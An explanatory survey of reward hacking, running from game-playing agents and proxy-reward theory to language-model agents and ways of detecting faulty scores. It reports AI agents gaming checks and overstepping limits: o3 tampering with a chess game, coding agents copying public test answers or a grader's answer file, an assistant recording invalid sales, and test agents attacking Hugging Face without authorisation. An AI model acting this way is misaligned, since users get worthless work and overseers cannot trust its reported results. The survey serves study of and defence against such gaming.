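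For a designer with a task in mind, the exploit is a failure whatever it reveals about the algorithm. A studio that wants a computer opponent for Q\*bert can't use one that makes the platforms blink. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such problems aren't limited to simulators, because designers make wrong assumptions about real systems too. In their example, the designer of a program for directing traffic assumes that the software controlling the routes has no bugs or security holes, but a sufficiently capable agent might find one and use it.

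Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six stages of strategy that emerged from competition, and present these stages as evidence that simple rules can produce complex tool use. In their discussion, they also list surfing as an example of agents exploiting inaccuracies in the environment, and call for ways to build environments without such unwanted behaviour. These judgements are compatible because surfing is good evidence that the seekers could discover a long and unlikely sequence of actions, even though it would not help a robot move real boxes.

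What counts as a defect in a game can depend on what the agent is for. In Breakout and many other Atari games, the player has to press a certain button to begin, and sometimes again after losing a life. An agent that doesn't press it can sit idle for a long time and fill its stored experience with useless frames. Toromanoff and colleagues insist that this is not a bug, since an agent meant to play any game should learn to start one. A designer who only wanted a good Breakout player could reasonably have the software press the button.

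### Agents that look for bugs on purpose

Game studios can use this tendency by letting agents play unfinished games and checking how they score points. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) tried this at the game company Electronic Arts and described it in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Studios already used scripted characters to test levels, but these usually follow routes the developers have marked as walkable, so they rarely go anywhere unexpected. The scripts may also need rewriting whenever the game changes.

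The researchers built small test levels for a shooting game and gave agents points for moving towards a goal. Agents lost the same number of points for moving away, so they couldn't gain points by going back and forth. In one level, players could walk through a wall that looked solid because the researchers had left out the invisible surface that normally stops them. A scripted character walked around the wall. The learning agent explored much of the level, found that it could go through the wall and came to use this as its normal route.

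Bergdahl and colleagues consider it an advantage that the agent has no information about how people are supposed to play. A human tester may never try to walk through a wall because they expect walls to be solid, but the agent has no such expectation.

Another level had five places where a player would get stuck. The researchers marked where each agent was when its time ran out, and the marks clustered in all five places. Getting stuck lowered an agent's score, so a fully trained agent would have avoided these places. The designer has to look at failed attempts during training to find such bugs, whereas the missing wall shows up in the finished agent's route.

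The system took about 30,000 actions a second, which the researchers equate to 3,000 people each taking ten. The method could also help compare the difficulty of levels. Agents needed 299 million frames to reach 80% of the maximum reward on a course with jumps and climbs, and 342 million when some of its platforms moved.

These tests are a limited demonstration because the researchers had planted the bugs and knew where to look. The reward also affects which bugs an agent is likely to find. An agent rewarded for reaching a goal may stumble on a faulty wall early in training, but it has no reason to keep walking through the wall if doing so leads it away from the goal. Bergdahl and colleagues recommend using learning agents to supplement scripted tests, and giving each agent a single, well-isolated task.

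## What stronger optimisation does to a faulty score

An agent with a larger network, longer training or a deeper search usually finds higher-scoring strategies than a weaker one. If the score has a flaw, the stronger agent may learn the intended play well enough to have no use for an exploit, or it may find an exploit that a weaker agent would have missed. Researchers study this by comparing the *proxy reward*, which the agent maximises, with the *true reward*, which measures how well it does the intended task. They can calculate both in an experiment, but the designer of a real agent often has only the proxy.

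### Picking the best of many strategies

Suppose a program tries a number of strategies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, where

proxy score = true value + error

Suppose a strategy's proxy score is the sum of its true value and an error. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the program tries 1,000 strategies, the highest proxy score is about 4.6 on average. Only half of that, 2.3, is true value. The other half is error, because selecting the highest score favours strategies that the score overrates.

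Trying more strategies still raises the winner's true value, from an average of 1.1 with ten tries to 3.4 with a million. If all errors behaved like this, a stronger optimiser would waste half its effort but do no harm.

An exploit is a rare strategy whose score has a far larger error than usual. Suppose one strategy in 1,000 is an exploit with a true value of 0 and an error of +50. Once the program has tried an exploit, no ordinary strategy can outscore it. The chance that *n* tries include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

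| Strategies tried | Chance of finding an exploit | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average true value | True value if there were no exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 8.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 50 | 0.02 | 2.6 |

In a single run, this happens more abruptly than in the averages. The true value tends to rise slowly until the program tries its first exploit, when the proxy score jumps to 50 and the true value drops to 0 in one step. A designer who tests a small version of the program with ten tries has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but the full version, with 5,000 tries, is almost certain to fail.

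The exploit surprises the designer only if exploits are rare. If one strategy in five were an exploit, even the small version of the agent would probably find one, and the designer could correct the score before building a stronger version.

### Larger networks and lower true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether trained agents behave this way in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies. They wrote nine faulty rewards, trained agents on each and measured the true reward separately. To vary the agents' strength, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

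| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the junction | Abrupt fall |
| Pandemic | Gives too little weight to health | No fall |
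| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No fall |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Fall, but not abrupt |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, it fell sharply at a certain network size, where the agent switched to a different way of playing. Pan and colleagues call these switches *phase transitions*.

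In one of the traffic cases, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road, among simulated human drivers. Its proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars, and the intended task was to keep journeys short. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there, so the others never had to slow down.

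A made-up example with 20 cars, one of which has to merge with the rest, shows how average speed and average journey time can both rise. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres a second and cover the next kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stops instead, the other 19 travel at 25 metres a second and take 40 seconds each. The average speed rises to 23.75 metres a second, but if the stopped car takes an hour to cover the kilometre, the average journey time rises to 218 seconds.

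Pan and colleagues varied the agents' strength in other ways. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward hardly changed but the true reward fell. More testing for infections gave the pandemic agent better information, with a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, the true reward had not fallen as networks grew when the proxy undervalued smooth movement. But when the researchers trained an agent on that proxy for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. A proxy that works when agents become stronger in one way may therefore fail when they become stronger in another.

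A bad proxy can still rise and fall with the true reward, so a designer who checks only this correlation may miss the fault. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation from 30 episodes for each agent they checked, and it was usually strongly positive, even where the agents hacked the reward. It was also higher early in training than at the end. This fits the arithmetic above, since a sample of ordinary play contains few exploits and is poor evidence of the strategies that a stronger agent will find.

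The traffic results are the clearest evidence, because a car that never joins the road has failed. The diabetes result depends more on the researchers' choice of true reward. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which Pan and colleagues counted as worse because they assumed a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger network. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only if early restrictions are as unpopular as the researchers assumed.

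### When a proxy can be hacked at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could choose a proxy that no amount of optimisation would turn against the intended task. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ is the expected return under the proxy reward, and J₂ is the expected return under the intended reward. If J₁(π′) > J₁(π) but J₂(π′) < J₂(π), an agent that moves from policy π to policy π′ improves its score and does worse at the intended task.

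One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the others. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another with a higher true reward.

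This holds only if the robot never chooses at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. Its expected true reward is 1.9 and its expected proxy reward is 0.9. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both. The proxy gives the worse robot a higher score, so it is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that in every finite game where policies can choose moves at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return and so can't guide an agent.

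A policy's return is the sum, over every move in every state, of the reward for that move multiplied by how often the policy makes it there, with later visits discounted. If these *visit counts* are treated as coordinates in a space with many dimensions, each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. When two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can freely adjust the probabilities of its moves can take that step.

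Restricting the policies doesn't necessarily help. A designer might consider only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, since a good learning algorithm should end up with one of those. Skalse and colleagues proved that the same result applies to this set, and to policies that nearly always choose the same move in each state. The result holds because both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

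If the set of policies is finite, however, for instance if it contains only policies with no randomness, there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward without reversing its ranking of any two policies. Finding one can require care. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 point per room is safe for a robot that makes no random choices. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

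A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. In the lagoon race with γ = 0.99 and B = 1,000, finishing scores 134 and lapping scores 85, while a boat that took 300 steps to finish would score only 49. Lapping scores higher than this slow finish, so the points are hackable, but the best-scoring policy is still to finish.

The definition also covers policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, although an agent that maximises the proxy is unlikely to reach most of them. A later paper, *Correlated Proxies* (2024), uses a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some existing *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The car that stops on the slip road would count as hacking if ordinary merging gave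 shorter journeys.

By this standard, a repair can succeed without making the proxy rank every policy correctly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for its repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This guarantee doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues because it is weaker. It compares only those two policies, while their definition covers every possible pair.

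### Where the true reward starts to fall

Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't show when a particular agent will start to do worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same space of visit counts to explain why the true reward can rise and then fall.

In this space, the possible policies form a solid shape with flat walls, because the rules of the game limit which combinations of visits an agent can achieve. Training starts somewhere inside the shape and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too.

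Eventually the path reaches a wall. The agent can still raise the proxy by moving along the wall, but this may lower the true reward. In a two-dimensional example, the proxy increases straight up, and the path meets a sloping wall after one unit. It then follows the wall one unit to the left and half a unit up. The true reward increases in a direction either 60° or 20° to the right of the proxy's.

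| Position | Proxy reward | True reward, 60° apart | True reward, 20° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Where the path meets the wall | 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Far end of the wall | 1.5 | −0.12 | 1.07 |

An agent that continues with the worse proxy loses more than it had gained, while one with the better proxy benefits. For this wall, the change from benefit to loss happens at an angle of about 27°. Karwowski and colleagues proved that each unit of movement along such a path raises the proxy by no more than the unit before it. Later walls therefore push the path further from the proxy's direction, which is why the danger grows as optimisation continues.

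The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. The designer first sets an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first policy for which

(J(next) − J(now)) / distance < sin θ · ‖R‖

J is the proxy return, and the distance is between the visit counts of the current policy and the next one. ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector, leaving out any part that can't affect how it ranks policies. In the example, this length is 1 and the proxy rises by 0.45 per unit along the wall. An agent with the worse proxy should stop when it reaches the wall, because the sine of 60° is 0.87, which is more than 0.45. An agent with the better proxy can continue, because the sine of 20° is only 0.34.

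Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small artificial games, including grids, trees and games with random rules. They generated pairs of random rewards, then blended them to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. They varied the strength of optimisation by changing how consistently the agent chose the best move. In 19.3% of 30,400 tests, the true reward rose and then fell. The falls tended to be larger for proxies further from the true reward. Agents with lower discount factors had slightly smaller falls, but discounting explained only about 1% of the variation.

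The 19.3% figure shows that the pattern is common in these games, but it isn't the chance that a designer's own reward will fail, because designers don't choose rewards at random and don't usually work with games this small.

The stopping rule prevented the fall in every test, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of game. The loss occurs because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the limit θ could start to fall, when often the actual true reward would have kept rising. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule also needs the visit counts, which take a lot of computation to estimate in a large game.

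An early period of improvement isn't guaranteed either. When Osei trained the cleaning robot on its faulty sensor, the true reward stayed near zero throughout training, so stopping early would not have produced a good policy. The robot could cover dirt with a single action, but delivering it took a sequence of actions that random exploration rarely completes. The experiment used one small layout, so it shows only that this can happen.

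### When more skill removes an exploit

In other cases, a stronger agent plays more as the designer intended. One Riverraid reward gave agents points for staying alive and deducted points for firing, while the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks generally steered better, survived longer and fired less. They also passed more checkpoints, which raised the game score, so both rewards improved. Some agents, however, found a bug that let the plane survive while stopped at the start of the level.

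The Minecraft agent also seems to have avoided phantom items because it was skilled enough to reach the larger rewards they blocked. A less skilled agent could not reach those rewards, so it had nothing to lose from the items. In NetHack, skill had the opposite effect, because only an agent that could survive long enough could use the hallucination trick.

The lagoon race can show both effects. Let γ be 0.99 and B be 1,000, but suppose boats differ in how quickly they can finish the race or complete a lap.

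| Boat | Steps to finish | Steps per lap | Value of finishing | Value of lapping forever | Best-scoring play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 300 | 30 | 49 | 85 | Lap |
| Competent | 200 | 30 | 134 | 85 | Finish |
| Expert | 200 | 10 | 134 | 284 | Lap |

A beginner boat steers so slowly that it scores more by circling than by going for the finishing bonus. Once a boat can reach the finish line in fewer than about 245 steps, finishing scores more, so further learning favours it. Circling becomes the higher-scoring option again when a lap takes 20 steps or fewer, and the expert boat has found a tight turn that completes one in ten.

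As an agent becomes more skilled, it abandons an exploit if the intended play comes to score higher and it explores enough to discover this. Greater skill also uncovers higher-scoring exploits that require precision, endurance or a rare sequence of moves. If B were 300, every boat in the table would score better by lapping, and further training would only make the boats lap more efficiently.

A designer can estimate how many points the intended play will earn, but not how many an undiscovered exploit would earn. An agent's good behaviour at one level of skill is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when it becomes more skilled. Skalse and colleagues cite Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated running robot. When another team improved the optimisation, the robot learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

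## Language-model agents given a score to maximise

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, partly by reinforcement learning. It becomes an agent when a program carries out each action it outputs, such as a move in a text game or a computer command, and includes the result in its next input.

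A language-model agent can play a game without any training on it. A designer can describe the lagoon race in words, ask for as many points as possible and get an attempt straight away. The model's training text covers races, high scores and cheating, so the agent may infer that the designer wants the boat to finish. It may also infer that lapping earns more points than finishing, and so lap from the start. It can also reason about things outside the game, such as how somebody will check its score.

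A language-model agent often has a wider choice of actions than a program like AlphaZero, which can choose only legal moves when it plays chess. An agent that plays chess by running commands on a computer may also be able to change the computer's files, including those that record the game.

### Points and harmful conduct

In 2023, Alexander Pan and others published MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. The player chooses between written options and earns points for achievements in the story. The researchers used language models to label harmful conduct, such as deception, so they could compare an agent's points with the harm it did. They found some conflict between earning points and avoiding harm, and reduced the harm by instructing language-model agents to behave morally.

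An agent that lies to a character to earn points is playing within the game's rules. Its play is a failure only if the designer also cared how it earned the points, which the score did not measure.

### The boat race in text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned Leike and colleagues' gridworlds into text games. Four language models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The prompts showed the grid and listed the moves but did not explain the goal or how to earn points. In 50 steps of the boat race, an agent earns about 25 points whether it completes laps as intended or uses the back-and-forth exploit.

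| Model | Told to complete laps? | Average points | Hidden measure of progress round the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Yes | 6.82 | 21.96 |

In one episode, GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two cells after step 36, noted this in its reasoning and carried on. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini averaged far fewer points than the model that drove round. Its play resembles that of the boat that has not found the best strategy. Çağatan and Zhao also describe the untold Qwen3-235B-Instruct as exploiting the game, although it lost almost 20 points per episode.

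Their tomato-watering game, in which one cell makes every tomato look watered, gives better evidence of hacking. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points, but its score for tomatoes it had actually watered was 3.41.

Another game tests whether an agent avoids a cell that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on the hidden safety measure, but only because it mistook the cell for an item to collect and walked into it.

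Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the games. The models earned more points but did no better on the hidden measures, and sometimes did worse. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models could already play well enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, so they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

### Chess against a stronger engine

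In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, told language models to beat a strong chess engine. Some tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a *reasoning model* (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), did this in 88% of runs. The ordinary chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered only when the researchers explicitly nudged them to.

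The models had little chance of winning by legal moves, so tampering was probably the only way to do what the prompt asked. Murphy's program was in a similar position when it paused Tetris, but it could only press the controller's buttons. The chess study is a single, rather artificial case, and rates of reward hacking vary greatly between tasks. *Every Model Cheats* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in more than 30% on research engineering tasks.

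### Hacking in training and gaming at deployment

When a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning, reward hacking works as it does in the Atari agents, except that the model can also reason its way to an exploit. After training, the model's parameters are normally fixed. If a user then asks it to reach a sales quota and it records an invalid sale, it receives no reward and learns nothing from the result. The quota is only part of the text it has read. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls this *deployment-time specification gaming* and distinguishes it from reward hacking during training.

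A deployed model may repeat an exploit that training reinforced, or follow a more general habit, learned in training, of doing whatever passes the check. It may also find a new exploit by reasoning about the current task, as a search program would. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code to fit particular tests partly because its training had rewarded this. For most commercial models, outsiders can't check where an exploit came from because they have no access to the training records.

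In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the test's scorer, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had reached an answer, so this effort gained them no points. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced similar kinds of cheating, which may have contributed to the incident.

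### What raises or lowers the rate

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user would not want. They include the following:

- In a data-entry task, one of the files describing the work is empty. The model can report this or invent an answer that passes a loose check.
- A salesperson's assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.
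- In two sets of programming problems, one test expects a wrong answer, so only incorrect code passes every test.
- A customer-service agent must send each customer a link for rating its performance, but can leave the link out when the customer is angry.

In the last of these, the researchers took the rate at which a model left out the link for angry customers and subtracted the rate for friendly ones. If a model left it out for 40% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate would be 30%. A model that left out the link by mistake, equally often for both groups, would score 0.

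Every leading model in the study gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Developers have since replaced all three with newer models, so the study's comparisons between training methods are now more useful than its ranking of models.

The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. Developers had made the second model in each pair by training the first one further, partly with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the second model gamed more often than the first, by between 32% and 170%. With increases of that size, a model that gamed 10% of tasks before the further training would game between 13% and 27% afterwards. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

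Part of the increase may reflect greater ability. Some of the earlier models never got far enough in the harder settings, such as data entry, to cheat. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found a larger gap between two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained further mainly on examples, used exploits in 0.6% of tests, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained further by reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The difference is in the same direction as in the four pairs, but Thaman acknowledges that other parts of the models' training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

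Giving models more time to reason had a weaker effect. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, all six models with adjustable reasoning gamed more often at high effort than at low effort, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with high effort. Reasoning can help a model find an exploit, but can also lead it to reconsider using one.

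The wording of the task made more difference in some settings than in others. Telling models to skip any data-entry task they could not do cut the gaming rate to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. A similar option in the programming problems worked less well. Explicitly forbidding the exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but helped less with programming. Such a ban is hard to write in practice because the user has to know the exploit in advance.

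### Chasing a public score

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user keeps asking for a better score. They asked coding agents to improve a program that learns to predict things such as the price of a house or the breed of a dog in a photograph. Each agent had training data and a smaller public test set, and could see the correct answers to both. After each round, a simulated user reported the public test score and demanded an improvement. The researchers also measured the program on a private test that the agent never saw.

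The public score is a proxy for how well the program predicts new cases. An agent can raise it by copying the public answers into its predictions, which does not improve the private score. In a first trial, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each worked on a single task five times. All ten runs reached 100% on the public test, while accuracy on the private test stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first used an exploit after 1.4 rounds on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so after 3.6 rounds.

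The full benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs, and each attempt lasted up to 30 rounds. Chen and colleagues found exploits in 403 runs (30%), including at least one run of every task. The paper's conclusion gives 462 such runs, but the rates reported for the separate groups of models fit 403. A language model judged each round, and in a sample it agreed with the majority of human judges 92% of the time. Most of its errors were missed exploits.

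Agents with higher private scores tended to use exploits more often. The rank correlation between the two was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. After 30 rounds, GPT-5.4 had used an exploit in 97% of its runs, but its private scores were only slightly above the middle of the range. Chen and colleagues explain that in many GPT runs the agent copied the answers early and stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score, so it did little further work on the program itself.

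This is weaker evidence about ability than the correlation suggests, because the 13 agents came from four families that behaved very differently. The GPT agents exploited in 61% of runs and the Claude agents in 27%, while DeepSeek R1 and the older Llama models rarely did. Differences in how the companies trained their models could produce much the same ranking.

The families also tended to use different exploits. GPT agents mostly copied the answers, while Claude agents more often added the public test to the training data. Training on the public test is easier to defend because the original instructions did not forbid it, and a person who wanted the best possible program might well use every labelled example but would have no such reason to copy answers into the predictions.

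Chen and colleagues varied the user's tone on three tasks with four agents, which gave 12 runs for each version:

| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Relative private performance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Demanding | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

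The polite user got by far the best private results. In the 1,326 main runs, the user took the demanding tone, with messages such as "This still is not enough!!!", so a more patient user would probably see fewer exploits than the headline figure suggests.

Clear instructions had an even larger effect. Without any warning, all 12 runs used an exploit. When the prompt described the public answers as part of a test and not as training data, nine still did. When the prompt banned using the answers for training, tuning or prediction, only one did. In one run with the milder wording, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that it should not train on the answers, then copied them into its predictions. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the public test and 0.01 on the private one.

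### Whether the tests invite it

A sceptic could say that these researchers set traps by giving a model a task it can't do honestly, leaving an easy exploit available, pressing it for a high score and then calling the result a failure. In one of their multiple-choice settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues even tell the model in the prompt which wrong answer will earn the most points. Picking that answer may be a reasonable interpretation of what the user wants.

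Uuk, Koivula and colleagues give this objection some support in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that could make AI systems hard to control, and found none whose results they could confidently apply to real use. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and only two of its studies concern reward hacking.

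Much of the objection does not apply to Thaman's tests. The prompt gives the agent a task and does not mention scores, pressure or cheating. Every task has an honest solution, and the 13 models each completed between 76% and 89% of the tasks. The tests keep the grading files near the agent's work, as many ordinary tests of coding agents do. In one run, o3 had to search a large log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps.

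Exploit rates in these tests ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates are much lower than those in the chess study or AgentPressureBench, so the sceptic is probably right that those set-ups produce more gaming than ordinary work would. But pressure and impossible goals can't be the only causes, since some models used exploits without either.

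Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat. The typical honest solution then took 23 steps instead of 12, and o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The two Claude models that had used no exploits on the standard tasks used them on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder tasks, though an increase this small in any one model could be chance. A low exploit rate on easy tasks therefore does not reliably predict the rate on harder ones.

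Outside experiments, a user may set an impossible task without knowing that a file is missing or a test is wrong. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes persistence as an important precursor of gaming, because an agent that keeps trying after it has run out of honest methods may start looking for loopholes. Some models in the eight settings reported the problem or accepted a lower score, and most settings had at least one model that rarely gamed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues take this as a sign that the intended behaviour was clear enough to follow.

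Artificial tests can also make models look better than they are, because a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned being tested. But the researchers could read only part of the models' reasoning, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

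## Detecting and repairing a faulty score

A designer can find some faults in a score before the agent plays any games, but others appear only during training, when the agent exploits them. It therefore helps to check the scoring rules on paper first, then track the agent's play with a measure other than its score.

### Before training

The designer can begin by listing every reward the agent can collect more than once. For each one, the list should record how the agent becomes able to collect it again, how long that takes and how many points it gets. The lagoon race has one entry, 30 points every 30 steps. In Road Runner, the entry would be the first level, which a player can partly replay by dying. In StarCraft, it would be damage to shields that regenerate. The last two are easy to miss because the agent has to lose a life, or let an enemy recover, before it can collect again.

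A second list covers every way the game can end and every way the agent can keep it from ending, such as pausing Tetris. The designer should work out what each ending is worth to an agent that can't yet do the task, since that agent will be choosing between them early in training. This calculation shows that falling into the pit scores better than wandering.

The designer then needs to estimate the best score available without doing the task. Simple programs can provide a lower limit, such as one that does nothing, one that presses buttons at random and one that pursues repeatable rewards. Osei ran such a check on the cleaning gridworld before training any agent. The two hand-written programs had almost equal sensor scores but delivered an average of 0 and 3.6 of the four patches of dirt, so the sensor could not distinguish cleaning from hiding.

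A stronger check is to make the intended task impossible and then train an agent. If the designer of the lagoon race blocks the channel to the finish, any points the boat still earns can be earned without finishing.

Suppose the race stops after 1,000 steps and the finishing bonus B is 300. A boat that goes straight to the finish gets 300 points, while one that never finishes can get 990 by doing 33 laps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are 40 and 85, so the points fail the check with or without discounting. If B is 1,000, the totals are nearly equal at 1,000 and 990, but the discounted returns are 134 and 85. The designer should use the discount factor from training, because it determines which play the agent will prefer.

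These checks cover only what the designer thinks of or the test agent finds. Nobody would have put Q\*bert's blinking platforms on a list.

### During training

The table below shows an invented training run in the lagoon race with B = 300 and a limit of 1,000 steps. At first the boat wastes most of its time turning back and forth, but it gradually learns to lap without pausing.

| Stage of training | Points per game | From laps | From finishing | Average furthest progress towards the line | Games finished |
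|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 90 | 0 | 8 of 200 steps | 0% |
| Middle | 450 | 450 | 0 | 3 of 200 steps | 0% |
| Late | 990 | 990 | 0 | 0 of 200 steps | 0% |

A designer who plotted only the points would think the training run had succeeded. Splitting the score by source shows that every point came from laps. The finish rate is 0% throughout, which early in training could mean that the boat is still learning to finish. The falling values in the progress column show that it is learning to do something else.

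The boat's total score is also a warning sign. By the middle of training, it reaches 450, but a boat that goes straight to the finish can't score more than 300. The same warning sign appeared in the CoastRunners scores.

Splitting the score does not expose every exploit. The StarCraft agents that handed their units to the built-in player earned all their points from real victories, and the researchers discovered the trick by watching them play. The choice of games to watch also matters. The Q\*bert agent scored highly in only eight of its 30 test games, so someone watching five at random would have had about an 18% chance of missing all eight. Watching the highest-scoring game would have been enough to reveal the glitch.

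### A measure the agent never receives

The finish rate in the lagoon race is an example of a *hidden performance measure*, which the designer records but never uses as a reward. Leike and colleagues gave each of their gridworlds such a measure. They call the challenge a *robustness problem* when the measure equals the reward, because the agent only has to earn the reward under difficult conditions. When the two differ, the reward leaves out something the designer wants, and they call the challenge a *specification problem*.

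The hidden measure is clockwise progress round the track in the boat race, and the number of tomatoes that are actually wet in the tomato-watering game. Each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so an agent that stands in the cell where they all look watered gradually falls behind on this measure.

Leike and colleagues could write exact measures because they had built the games. They warn that each measure works only for its own game and that, in real tasks, nobody has a formula for everything the designer wants. Designers can instead use a rougher measure whose weaknesses differ from the score's. In the NetHack task of finding the Oracle, for example, checking how deep the agent had gone would have exposed the false success.

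The measure must also stay out of training. If the designer runs 100 training runs and keeps the one with the best finish rate, the finish rate has become a target too, and that run may have ranked first because of a flaw in how the program records a finish.

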